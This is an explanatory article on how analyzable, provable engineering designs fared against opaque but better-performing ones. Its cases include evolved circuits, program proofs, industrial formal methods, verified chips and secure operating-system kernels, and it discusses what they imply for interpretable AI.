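# When analyzable engineering designs lost out to opaque but higher-performing alternatives

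## What makes a design analyzable?

Engineers can work out on paper how some designs, such as a roof truss or a short program, will behave before anyone uses them. They also build things that do a job better but that they can only test, and machine learning has put many of these into daily use. People have had to choose between the two kinds for the same job in software, processor design, statistics, aviation and artificial intelligence (AI). How those choices turned out bears on whether AI developers can build systems whose safety follows from the design and doesn't have to be inferred from tests.

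An engineer designing a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one would normally give it a clock, count the ticks between one rise of the input and the next, and compare the count with a threshold. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that does the same task without a clock. Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection, to find the wiring for a block of 100 logic cells on a chip that software can rewire. The algorithm started with 50 random configurations, loaded each onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored it on how much its average output voltage differed between the two pitches. It then bred the next generation mostly from the high scorers, with random mutations. After about 4,100 generations, the circuit could cleanly distinguish the two tones, and the working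 part of the final circuit used only 32 cells.

Thompson then tested which cells mattered by holding their outputs constant and checking whether the circuit still worked. Some of the cells it needed had no wired path to the output. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but unwanted pulses appeared in the output when he warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C.

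The clocked circuit is an *analyzable design*, meaning an engineer can derive its relevant behaviour from its structure, by proof or calculation, before using it. Its clock rate and threshold determine which tones it will accept on any chip that runs the logic correctly. Thompson's circuit is an *opaque design*. It works in tests, but nobody can in practice derive its behaviour from its structure. The circuit obeys ordinary physics, so the derivation is possible in principle, but Thompson noted that a person designing it on paper would need coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon in it.

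### Proving a small program

Software shows most clearly what "derive" means. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare argued that one can in principle deduce all the properties of a program from its text, and he supplied a notation for doing so. He wrote P {Q} R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. The precondition P and the postcondition R together form a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do.

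Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, giving a quotient q and a remainder r. All the variables are nonnegative whole numbers.

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    (r := r − y;  q := 1 + q)
```

The precondition is "true", which places no requirements on the program's starting state. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y.

The proof works backwards through the assignments. For a statement to be true of a variable after an assignment, it must be true of the assigned expression beforehand. For x = r + y × q to hold after q := 0, x = r + y × 0 must hold before it. For that to hold after r := x, x = x + y × 0 must hold at the start, and it always does. Therefore x = r + y × q is true when the loop begins.

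Now suppose the equation is true at the start of a pass through the loop. We also know that y ≤ r, or the loop would have stopped. The pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, so the right-hand side becomes (r − y) + y × (1 + q), which equals r + y × q. The equation therefore stays true after any number of passes. The loop stops only when r < y, so both halves of the postcondition hold at that point. Hoare's formal version takes twelve lines, and he called it "excessively tedious".

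Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, claims that the advantage of proof is that one argument covers a whole domain of inputs that nobody could try one by one. A tester checking a program that divides x by y would try x = 17 and y = 5, get the quotient q = 3 and remainder r = 2, and go on to the next pair. If x and y are 32-bit numbers, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need more than 580 years to test them all.

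A tester who tries y = 0 will see at once that the loop never ends, because it subtracts nothing on each pass. The proof does not rule this out. The theorem remains true because P {Q} R covers only runs that finish, a limit Hoare stated himself. Proving that the loop ends requires a stronger precondition, y > 0, and a further argument that r drops by at least 1 on every pass and cannot go below zero.

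A worse flaw in the specification is that it doesn't require x and y to keep their original values. Given y > 0, the program x := 0; r := 0; q := 0 meets the same postcondition, since 0 = 0 + y × 0 and 0 < y. A proof of that program would be valid even though the program doesn't divide anything.

### The trusted base

The specification is part of a proof's *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to show that the program will work as intended. Hoare also included the hardware, the computer's arithmetic, and the compiler, which translates the program for the machine. A computer given a number too large for it may halt, stick at the largest value it can hold, or wrap round to the bottom of its range. A proof that assumes one of these behaviours does not apply to a machine with another.

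*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes how a program that had been proved correct failed because the proof's assumption about arithmetic was wrong. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. Bentley had proved the routine correct and then tested it. It computes the midpoint of the range as (low + high) / 2, which is right for mathematical integers, but in Java a sum above 2³¹ − 1 wraps round to a negative number and the program fails. This happens only with lists of about a billion items or more, which were too large for anyone to test in the 1980s, and the bug went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had written the same error into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. Computing the midpoint as low + (high − low)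 / 2 fixes the error.

Bentley did his proof by hand. In a *machine-checked proof*, a small, trusted program checks every step, which removes slips of reasoning. A checker would have caught this bug if someone had given it a model of the machine with 32-bit arithmetic, where the midpoint step fails. With a model that used unbounded integers, it would have accepted the step, and the proof would have been as misleading as before. Bloch advised both proving programs and testing them.

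### Which property, and how much of it

A claim that a system is "verified" is incomplete until it names the property and the environment. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to be verified. One could prove that a division routine never crashes even if it returns zero for every input and is therefore useless for division.

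Some properties are easier to specify than others. Seshia and colleagues think it is straightforward to specify that a self-driving car must keep a minimum distance from every other object. They offer no such specification for the part of the car that distinguishes humans from other objects, and they suspect that writing one may be impossible for some learned components. The same car can therefore be analyzable in one respect and opaque in another. Wing argues more generally that people can verify only what they can formalize, and she doubts that transparency or ethics will ever be formalized.

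Even for a single property, analyzability comes in degrees. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average the networks were right 99.92% of the time. Because there are only about 17 million possible inputs, one can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all of them, which takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. This method does not scale, and the researchers stopped at four numbers because a longer list would have made the exhaustive check infeasible.

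They then looked for shorter proofs by working out how the networks operate. Each network gives far more weight to larger numbers and copies whichever number gets the most weight. A proof that uses part of this explanation takes about 2²⁵ operations, which makes it some four million times shorter, and guarantees an accuracy of 95%. A proof of 2²¹ operations guarantees 70%. The guarantee shrinks even though the network is the same, because the explanation does not account for everything inside the network and a proof has to assume the worst about the rest. A programmer who wrote the same function as a loop that keeps the largest number seen so far could prove it correct in a few lines for lists of any length.

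### Design and search

The loop and the network came about in different ways. Thompson describes conventional designers as breaking a system into parts they can understand separately, restricting how the parts may interact, and repeating the process at successively higher levels. The restrictions are there to help the designer. They rule out many arrangements that would work well, but they also let someone else follow the result later.

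In design by search, an engineer defines a score, and a program generates candidates and keeps the better ones. No step requires anyone to understand why a candidate works. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a recent case from the University of Southern California, where Vinay Chenna designs radio chips by dividing the layout into a grid of tiny metal pixels. His program flips pixels at random, simulates the circuit after each change, and undoes any change that does not improve performance. A commercial foundry has made the chips, and Chenna and his supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, say that they outperform conventional designs. Hashemi, who has designed such circuits by hand for nearly 30 years, says he cannot explain why these are better.

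Engineers can sometimes calculate what a design will do even when they cannot explain it. Chenna's program could not work without a simulator that predicts each layout's performance. *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hornby, Globus and colleagues, 2006) describes the same dependence for a spacecraft antenna evolved for NASA. Expert designers would probably not have produced the antenna's shape, yet the method works only where fast and accurate simulators exist. For the properties the simulator covers, such a design is analyzable in the sense used here, however odd it looks. Thompson scored the physical chip instead of a simulation, so he had no calculation of what it would do.

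*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested why search tends to produce tangled designs. The researchers evolved small networks to judge whether an eight-pixel "retina" showed a target pattern on both its left and right halves, a task that splits naturally in two. When they selected only for correct answers, none of the 50 runs produced a network with separate modules for the two halves. When they also selected, more weakly, for short connections, 56% of runs did. Both tangled and modular networks could achieve perfect scores, so selecting only for correct answers did not favor the modular ones.

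The tidier networks also performed better, with a median score of 100%, against 98% for those without the connection cost. The evidence so far suggests the opposite for large AI systems. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI with most of their internal connections forced to zero. For a set of simple tasks, the part of the network that performed the task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability. The researchers understood some of these parts well enough to predict failures. One model judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging over the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would cause an error, and it did. However, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of comparable ability, and the researchers do not expect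 the method to yield a frontier model. Ordinary training does not push models towards readability in this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

### What counts as better, and how the choice turns out

The *performance gap* is how much better the opaque design does than the analyzable one. "Better" can mean faster, more accurate (right in a larger share of cases), richer in features, lower in price or, for the manufacturer, quicker to bring to market. Designs found by search can be better on some of these measures and not on others. NASA's evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, against five for the conventional one, and a change of orbit required only a few weeks of rework. Hashemi's group speaks of cutting design cycles from 6–12 months to two weeks or less.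 A company could prefer search for that reason alone, even if the finished chips were no better. Thompson's circuit used very little silicon but would be a poor choice for equipment that gets warm.

When an analyzable design competes with an opaque one, four outcomes are possible. The opaque design may almost entirely replace the analyzable one for that job. The analyzable design may survive in a niche, as program proof did while most programmers went on testing. Engineers may keep the analyzable design as a check on the opaque one. In *runtime assurance*, for example, a simple, analyzable monitor overrides an opaque component whenever that component leaves safe limits. Or the analyzable design may fall out of favor and later return because analysis has become cheaper or failure more expensive.

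## Why did most software go unproved, and where did proof take hold?

In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra envisioned that within the decade programmers would need only a few percent of the labour to build the kind of systems that then strained their abilities, and that these systems would be "virtually free of bugs". Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, quotes the lecture and concedes that thirty years later the industry had not come close. Amey worked for Praxis, a British company that built software with *formal methods*, mathematical techniques for specifying systems and proving that they meet the specification.

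Hoare (1996) recalls in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* that in the mid-1970s it was reasonable to expect unreliable components to limit the size of programs. Professionals delivered code with one to ten errors per thousand lines, so a million-line program would contain 1,000 to 10,000 errors, any of which could in principle bring down the whole system. Many researchers thought proof was the way to overcome this limit.

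Programs grew anyway, and almost nobody proved them correct. By 1996 telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code and received thousands of updates a year. Hoare cites Donald MacKenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths linked to dependence on computers. Only about ten of them were due to software errors, mostly wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment.

### Would anyone believe the proofs?

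In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1977, revised 1979), DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program proofs would not make people much more confident in software even if someone managed to write them.

Their argument starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A newly written proof is weak evidence. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, once announced contradictory results and swapped proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. Confidence builds as colleagues read a proof, referee it, rephrase it, generalize it and use it in other work. People take that trouble over theorems that are interesting and short to state. A theorem about a real program is usually neither, and at the time the proofs of even very simple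 programs ran to dozens of pages, so nobody would read them and find the mistakes.

DeMillo and colleagues argued against relying on machines to read the proofs. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line input-output package and comes back hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED", and they doubted that this would reassure the programmer. They also thought verification could not be fully automated, so people would have to guide the machine and would make mistakes that no colleague would ever catch.

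Defenders of program proof have a good reply to the second point. If a person guides the machine badly, the proof checker rejects the proof rather than accepting a false theorem. Nobody needs to read the 20,000 lines, but people do need to trust the checker, which many other users test on their own proofs. The checker therefore undergoes the social process, and the proofs it accepts don't each have to.

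In the early 1990s, the consultancy Logica had to prove that the design of Mondex, a smartcard for electronic cash, followed a security policy under which no transaction could create money. The team wrote more than 200 pages of proof by hand because it expected machine proof to dominate the project's cost. Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009), in *Verification and Formal Methods*, report that eight research groups returned to Mondex in 2006 with mechanical tools. Mechanizing the original proofs cost about 10% as much as the original development.

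The social process has also caught errors in programs less reliably than it would have to for the argument to hold. Many people read Bentley's binary search, but none of them reported its overflow bug for two decades.

A machine cannot tell whether a theorem is the one its users wanted, though, so people still have to read the theorem and judge. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes how the avionics company Rockwell Collins proved that its AAMP7G processor keeps secret and unclassified data apart. Evaluators from the US National Security Agency first reviewed whether the theorem captured separation. They then compared the model with the chip's code line by line, and finally reran the proof on their own copy of the prover, which was the easy part. The worry that DeMillo and colleagues had about long and messy theorems applies equally to specifications,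 although they were wrong to think that long proofs must go unchecked.

### Reliability by other means

Hoare had spent much of his career on proof, and in 1996 he tried to explain why the software industry had done so well without it. He credited practices familiar in every other branch of engineering.

The first was review, in which designers had to explain to a group of colleagues at each stage why they thought a design was correct, and the group could send it back. The next was testing, whose success puzzled him because tests cover a tiny fraction of what a program can do. His answer was that a good test checks the people and methods that produced the code. If a team's code fails, the managers should change how the team works, and if it passes a severe test the first time, the methods are probably sound.

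Most programmers used the cruder method of fixing errors as they turned up, which Hoare compared to fighting mosquitoes by swatting the ones that bite. Swatting works if there are two kinds of mosquito, a vicious kind that bites at once and a gentle kind that hardly ever does. He thought software errors were like this, because people use even general-purpose programs in stereotyped ways. Suppose users of a mature system report 100 new errors a year, each so obscure that it would not recur for 5,000 years. The code must then contain about 500,000 such errors. Fixing each one as it turned up would take 1,000 years to cut the error rate by a fifth, so it is better to leave them alone.

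His last explanation was over-engineering, the software equivalent of building a beam twice as strong as calculations require. Programmers checked for conditions that could never arise and distrusted every message from other parts of the system. In telephone exchanges, programs searched the central tables for implausible entries and reset them. On one embedded system, such checks raised the average time between crashes from hours to months.

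Hoare also argued that research on proof had helped indirectly. Researchers had worked out which language features make programs easy to reason about, and programmers adopted those features without doing the proofs. The most familiar is type checking, in which a compiler confirms that a variable only ever holds the kind of value declared for it. This check is a small proof about every program that the programmer doesn't have to write.

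### When an attacker chooses the input

The mosquito argument assumes that users encounter errors by accident. An attacker deliberately searches for the errors that rarely trouble ordinary users, and with 500,000 of them in the software, there are many to find.

Heartbleed, an error that researchers disclosed in 2014, fits the pattern. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, allowed one computer to send another a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. The code never compared the stated length with the real one. Ordinary software stated the right length, so the error caused no problems in normal use for two years. But an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Normal use would never have revealed the error, but an attempt to prove that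 the program reads only its own data would have.

Hoare's account therefore holds up for accidents but much less well for attacks. Security was the motive for HACMS, a US military research programme that used formal methods to eliminate exploitable bugs. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) write that until recently nobody could verify software complex enough to be useful. They credit the change to faster processors, more automation, better infrastructure, specialized logics, and writing code and proof together instead of proving finished code.

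Most of the industry responded to attacks with more of what Hoare had described: faster corrections, harsher tests and extra layers of defence. Some of it also moved to languages such as Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors of the Heartbleed kind, which is a narrow property but a proved one. Proof has limits against attackers, because someone has to state in advance what an attacker can do. In *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020), three quarters of respondents called formal methods an essential part of cybersecurity. Some doubters pointed to side channels, where secrets leak through something the model leaves out, such as how long a calculation takes.

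### Why companies stayed away

Nobody has surveyed a random sample of software companies on this subject. Respondents in the closest studies were mostly people who already used or liked formal methods.

Woodcock and colleagues collected data on industrial projects that had used the methods, 54 in their draft and 62 in the published version. In the draft's figures, quality improved in 92% of projects and fell in none. Work went faster in 30% and slower in 10%. Of the answers on cost, 4% reported a saving, 6% an increase, and 90% no effect or no data. The researchers call the sample highly biased, but even these enthusiasts could hardly have told a manager how much money the methods would save.

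Garavel and colleagues invited 170 leading experts to take a survey and got 130 replies. Asked about the effect of formal methods on industrial practice, 64% called it a partial success, 29% a partial failure and 3% a success. The experts could also tick up to twelve barriers from a list. The table groups some of these barriers by kind.

| Kind of barrier | Barrier | Share of experts |
|---|---|---|
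| Skills | Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Skills | The learning curve is steep | 63.8% |
| Tools | Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Tools | The methods do not fit the industrial design cycle | 66.9% |
| Cost | The methods cost too much for no visible immediate gain | 26.9% |
| Cost | The methods are too slow for time-to-market limits | 17.7% |
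| Change | Industrial practices change too often and too quickly | 8.5% |

Many of these experts teach formal methods, so it isn't surprising that they put training first. Users also rank it high. In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018), 216 people recruited through professional groups and mailing lists ranked skills and education as the second toughest obstacle. But companies have overcome the lack of training when they wanted to. Woodcock and colleagues describe a Japanese project to write the software for a new contactless payment chip. None of the 50 to 60 people on it had any experience with the formal method at the start. After some training, they wrote and tested a formal specification, and the chips went into millions of phones.

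Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents ranked scalability, meaning whether the methods can cope with large and varied systems, as the biggest obstacle. Experienced users worried about it more than beginners did. In *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), seven engineers expressed less concern. They use Dezyne, a commercial tool that checks the design of embedded software and generates code from it. When a component was too large to check, they split it until the check took minutes. Their account may be too favorable, since the tool's vendor picked the candidates for the study and one of the researchers works there.

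Cost ranks low in the table, but the experts don't pay for the software. Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* treats cost as central. It cites Microsoft's IronFleet project, which produced 5,000 lines of verified code in 3.7 person-years, or about four lines a day. By contrast, Cleanroom, a discipline of careful documentation and intensive code review without proofs, can bring errors below one per thousand lines without delaying delivery. *There Was No Formal Methods Winter* (2021), an issue of Wayne's newsletter Computer Things, adds that companies weigh proof against spending the same money on tests, reviews or a safer language, which for most products buy more correctness per dollar. A messaging app may well be better if it runs three times faster, even if it crashes once a week.

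This explains the record better than a lack of training does. Companies trained millions of people in other difficult techniques once those techniques paid.

Changing requirements are a relatively small obstacle to proof, at least when the proof is automatic. Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents rated maintaining proofs as the least difficult of the listed challenges. At Rockwell Collins, engineers building the software that routes flight data to cockpit screens used *model checking*, in which a program explores every state a design can reach. Miller says they reran their checks after every design change and found 98 errors in early versions. Hand proofs are much harder to adapt to changes. The Mondex team knew of a very small design change that would have made its task far easier, but the card's developers judged it too expensive because they were already well into the implementation.

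The last barrier, which was not on the experts' list, is the lack of any specification. Better tools and training make proofs easier, but they don't supply a missing specification. Wayne's example of a program that must distinguish parks from birds has this problem, as does the self-driving car that must recognize humans. Ordinary software can have a similar problem. One of the Dezyne users told Chiari and colleagues that the main problem was "Am I modelling the right thing?" Among Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents, those who planned to use formal methods less rated the gap between model and reality, which includes incomplete specifications, as the most difficult obstacle.

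### Line 14 and the B method

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 with no drivers. Its software starts and stops the trains and opens the train and platform doors. The developers wrote the safety-critical third of the software in B, a method Jean-Raymond Abrial designed for deriving programs from specifications.

An engineer using B begins with an abstract description of the system and an invariant, a condition that must always hold. For a train, the invariant might be that the doors are shut whenever the train is moving. The engineer then rewrites the description in steps, adding detail each time, until it is simple enough to translate into an ordinary programming language. At every step the tool generates small theorems to prove. Some state that each operation preserves the invariant, as each pass through Hoare's division loop preserved x = r + y × q. Others state that the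 more detailed version does only what the previous version allowed.

Woodcock and colleagues report that the line 14 project involved 115,000 lines of B, 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada, and 27,800 proofs. The prover completed about 92% of the proofs automatically, and guiding it through the rest took 7.1 person-months. The developers skipped unit tests, which check each piece of a program separately, and the software passed all its system-wide tests. According to Computer Things, the whole effort took six years, including the writing of two separate translators from B to Ada.

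The problem suited the method unusually well. The safety-critical code in each subsystem ran as a single uninterruptible task that repeated every 350 milliseconds, so the proofs did not have to cover events arriving in an awkward order. The operator controlled the track, the trains and the platforms, and railway engineers had known for generations what a signalling system must never allow. The earlier work also made later proofs easier. The driverless shuttle at Roissy airport used more B, 183,000 lines, but needed only 4.6 person-months of guided proof.

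Proof also helped the Paris network carry more passengers. An earlier system on the RER A commuter line, in service since 1989, was meant to raise traffic by 25% without making the line less safe, and its developers proved the safety-critical part. Without strong evidence of safety, the operator would have found it harder to justify running trains closer together.

### SPARK and the software warranty

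While Line 14's developers started from a special notation, Praxis removed features from a language its customers already used. IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) trace SPARK to work at Southampton University in the 1970s on a subset of Pascal. The SPARK of 1988 is a subset of Ada, and Praxis, which later became part of Altran, turned it into a commercial product. SPARK forbids two names from referring to the same piece of memory. Most languages allow this, so a change to one variable may silently alter another, and a proof has to consider that possibility everywhere. Programmers also annotate each SPARK routine with what it may read, what it may change and what it must guarantee, and a tool checks the code against the annotations.

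Amey reports the results from the vendor's side. Lockheed wrote the mission computer software for its C-130J transport aircraft in SPARK at a quarter of the expected cost. Most of the saving came from testing, because certification to the highest aviation level makes every late correction expensive to retest. For the MULTOS smartcard scheme, Praxis built the system that issues security certificates and offered to fix any departure from the specification at its own expense. Customers found four faults in about 100,000 lines of code in the first year. Developers produced 28 lines a day, compared with a typical industry rate of 10.

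These gains are impressive, but they seem to have come mainly from a precise specification and a language that rules out many errors, rather than from proof. Woodcock and colleagues note that Praxis did no correctness proofs on its formal security model for MULTOS and relied on reviews. Praxis did prove code for SHOLIS, a system that tells a ship's crew whether a helicopter can operate safely in the prevailing wind and sea. Amey says that proof removed more errors per hour of work on SHOLIS than unit testing did. Some problems still came out late. For example, the system had to tolerate someone pulling out a circuit board while it was running, which the specification's notation could not express.

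Tokeneer, an access-control system that Praxis built for the National Security Agency, is the best-known case. Three part-time staff built it in 260 person-days over a year, and Woodcock and colleagues report zero defects since delivery. But Wallenburg (2017), in *Safe and Secure Software Using SPARK*, shows a defect in the original release. Before multiplying a duration by ten, the code checked that the result would be in range by doing the same multiplication, which can itself overflow. A great deal of testing had missed this error, which is much like Bentley's.

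SPARK's users today choose how much to prove. They can rule out only basic defects, show that the program never misuses memory or overflows, or prove that it does everything its specification requires. NVIDIA is among the companies that use SPARK to prove critical software. Altran, a contractor, described the warranties it could offer by using this method as an advantage over its competitors.

### Chips, which nobody can patch cheaply

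Hardware makers adopted formal methods more readily than software companies did. An instruction set is already a fairly precise specification, and a manufacturer cannot patch a circuit after etching it into silicon.

In 1986 the British company Inmos began designing a chip with a unit for floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions, and found that testing it would take months. It started a parallel effort with Oxford University to derive the unit's microcode, the lowest-level program inside a processor, from a formal version of the arithmetic standard. The formal effort finished at least three months ahead of the conventional one, when each month's delay would have cost about $1 million. Woodcock and colleagues report that two bugs later came to light. A faulty translation program introduced one and someone introduced the other by hand-optimizing the finished code, and the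 proof covered neither step.

Rockwell Collins tried something similar in 1993 and 1994 on the AAMP5, a processor for aircraft, with NASA paying for outside help. The team described the chip at two levels, as a programmer sees it and as its registers and circuits behave. A function *abs* translates a low-level state *m* into the state the programmer would see. An instruction *I* carries out a sequence of microcode steps i₁ to iₙ, and the theorem to prove is:

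abs(iₙ(… i₁(m))) = I(abs(m))

Running the microcode and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then applying the instruction's specification. Miller reports that the team proved this for 11 of the 209 instructions, taking an average of 308 hours each. Writing the specification exposed two errors, and the proofs caught both of the subtle errors that the company had planted to test the method.

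A second project, the AAMP-FV, reduced the work to 38 hours per instruction. Experience and reuse explain part of the reduction, but the designers had also made the AAMP-FV easy to verify by limiting it to 80 instructions and leaving out pipelining, the technique of starting one instruction before the last has finished. Pipelining provided part of the AAMP5's threefold gain in speed over earlier models. Rockwell Collins built the AAMP5 but never manufactured the AAMP-FV.

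In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, because a few entries were missing from a table the circuit used to look up intermediate values. Ordinary testing had missed the fault because it affected so few pairs of numbers. Intel eventually offered to replace the chips and took a charge of $475 million. It then invested heavily in formal verification, especially for arithmetic, where the correct answer to every operation is known in advance. Amey quotes a 2003 Intel paper that describes the aim as "to prove design correctness rather than hunt for bugs". Intel did not have to give up speed, because its engineers proved properties of the fast circuits they already wanted to build.

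### Amazon checks designs and leaves the code

Engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, began using TLA+ in 2011. TLA+ is Leslie Lamport's language for describing a design rather than a program. An engineer writes down what each server may do next, including crashing or losing a message, and what must always be true, such as that the system never loses stored data. A model checker then tries every order of events for a small version of the system with, say, three servers.

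In 2015, Amazon's engineers described an error in the company's DynamoDB database that could lose data if failures and recoveries happened in a particular order. The shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed it. Engineers typically needed two or three weeks to learn enough of the specification language TLA+ to get useful results, a small effort compared with the harm a fault could cause in a service that thousands of companies depend on.

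Amazon kept the effort this low by giving up part of the guarantee. The model checker covers only small configurations, and programmers can still make mistakes when they turn the design into code. Wayne argues that this is often a sensible trade, because many failures in production come from the way components interact rather than from any single line. At Amazon's scale, rare sequences of events also happen often, so the bugs Hoare compared to gentle mosquitoes do cause harm.

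Amazon Web Services has since applied proof more directly to its customers' problems. In ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues' *Formal Methods in Industry*, Rod Chapman of Amazon Web Services says that automated reasoning lets the company verify properties for all users, storage buckets and networks at once, and that this builds customers' trust.

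## Why did provably secure operating systems fail to reach the market?

Amazon checks systems that it builds and runs itself, but in the 1970s the US Department of Defense wanted proof that operating systems it would buy from other companies were secure. It needed this proof because time-sharing let many people use one computer at once, with everyone's programs and data in the same memory. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, ran a mostly unclassified cargo service but occasionally had to classify a mission, and it wanted staff without clearances to keep using the same machine.

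An Air Force panel concluded in 1972 that users with different security clearances could not safely share any existing computer system. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, report that teams hired to break into existing systems had succeeded every time, and that the panel put the cost of working around the problem at $100 million a year. Roger Schell, the Air Force major who commissioned the study, proposed a *security kernel*, a small core that checks every request for data. If the kernel is correct, errors elsewhere in the operating system cannot leak secrets. An early demonstration kernel had only about 1,000 instructions.

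### A mathematical definition of security

A proof needed a specification, and David Bell and Leonard LaPadula supplied one between 1972 and 1976. Their model has two main rules. A program may not read a file classified above its own clearance. A program reading one file may not write to another with a lower classification. The second rule guards against a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while secretly copying classified data into an unclassified file.

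Bell and LaPadula's main theorem works like Hoare's argument about the division loop. If the system starts in a secure state and every permitted change preserves the rules, it stays secure however long it runs. Designers therefore have to check each kernel operation once, rather than imagine every possible attack.

Real systems needed exceptions to the rules. The program that manages a shared printer, for example, has to read top-secret documents and also write to the queue for unclassified ones, which the second rule forbids. Designers had to exempt such programs and show separately that they never mixed classification levels.

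The model also left out some ways of passing information, called *covert channels*. Suppose a top-secret program can open an unclassified file for reading, and the system stops programs from changing a file while another is reading it. An uncleared program can then tell whether the file is open by trying to write to it. By opening and closing the file, the top-secret program can send it a secret one bit at a time without breaking either rule. Closing all these channels slowed the system badly for honest users, so designers settled for limiting how fast the channels could carry information.

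In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z" that answers any request by downgrading every user and file to the lowest classification. He argued that Bell and LaPadula's theorem holds for System Z, much as Hoare's postcondition holds for a program that sets x, q and r to zero. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that specialists disputed whether System Z refuted the model.

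### What the Orange Book demanded

The Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after its cover, in August 1983. A new centre within the National Security Agency used it to grade commercial products. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* gives the number of evaluations completed in each class, including repeat evaluations of new versions and evaluations of a few products other than operating systems.

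| Class | Main addition | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users control who may see their files | 1 |
| C2 | Audit records, and no remains of deleted data in new files | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A formal proof that the specification fits the model | 4 |

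For A1, a developer had to write a formal model of the policy and a formal top-level specification of what each kernel operation does. The developer then had to prove that the specification obeyed the model, using a tool the centre had approved. The developer also had to provide evidence, though not necessarily a proof, that the code matched the specification.

Drafts of the Orange Book included a class A2, which required proof down to the source code, but the final version relegated this to a speculative section on what might lie beyond A1. The tools were not ready for such proofs. On one of the few early code proofs to be completed, highly trained specialists verified two to six lines a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At four lines a day, one specialist would have needed more than 50 years to verify a kernel of 50,000 lines.

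Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built a leading theorem prover, called proving only the design a "travesty". They particularly distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while an unrelated team wrote and proved the specification. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, so it made sense to look for design flaws first. He also doubted that anyone could finish a complete proof before the vendor had released another three or four versions. Neumann was right about where to start, but an A1 rating still didn't establish that the program customers ran was secure.

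### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, one of the largest computer makers of the time, began planning an A1 system for its VAX computers in 1981. Its customers already had programs written for the VMS and ULTRIX operating systems. Karger, Zurko and colleagues explain in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that a new kernel with an imitation of VMS on top would have cost about as much to develop as VMS itself. The imitation would also have needed updating whenever VMS changed.

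The team instead built a kernel that created *virtual machines*, software copies of a whole VAX computer. Each virtual machine ran an almost unmodified VMS or ULTRIX. The kernel gave each virtual machine and virtual disk a classification and controlled which machine could use which disk, without interpreting the files inside. An attacker who took over the VMS in one virtual machine would be confined to that machine.

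The VAX had not been designed to run virtual machines. Some of its instructions revealed or changed the processor's privilege level without transferring control to the kernel, so the team altered the microcode to make them do so. VMS also used all four of the processor's privilege levels, but the highest had to be reserved for the kernel, so the team made the top two levels of each virtual machine share one real level. This did not weaken VMS's security, because VMS already let programs at the second level move freely to the first.

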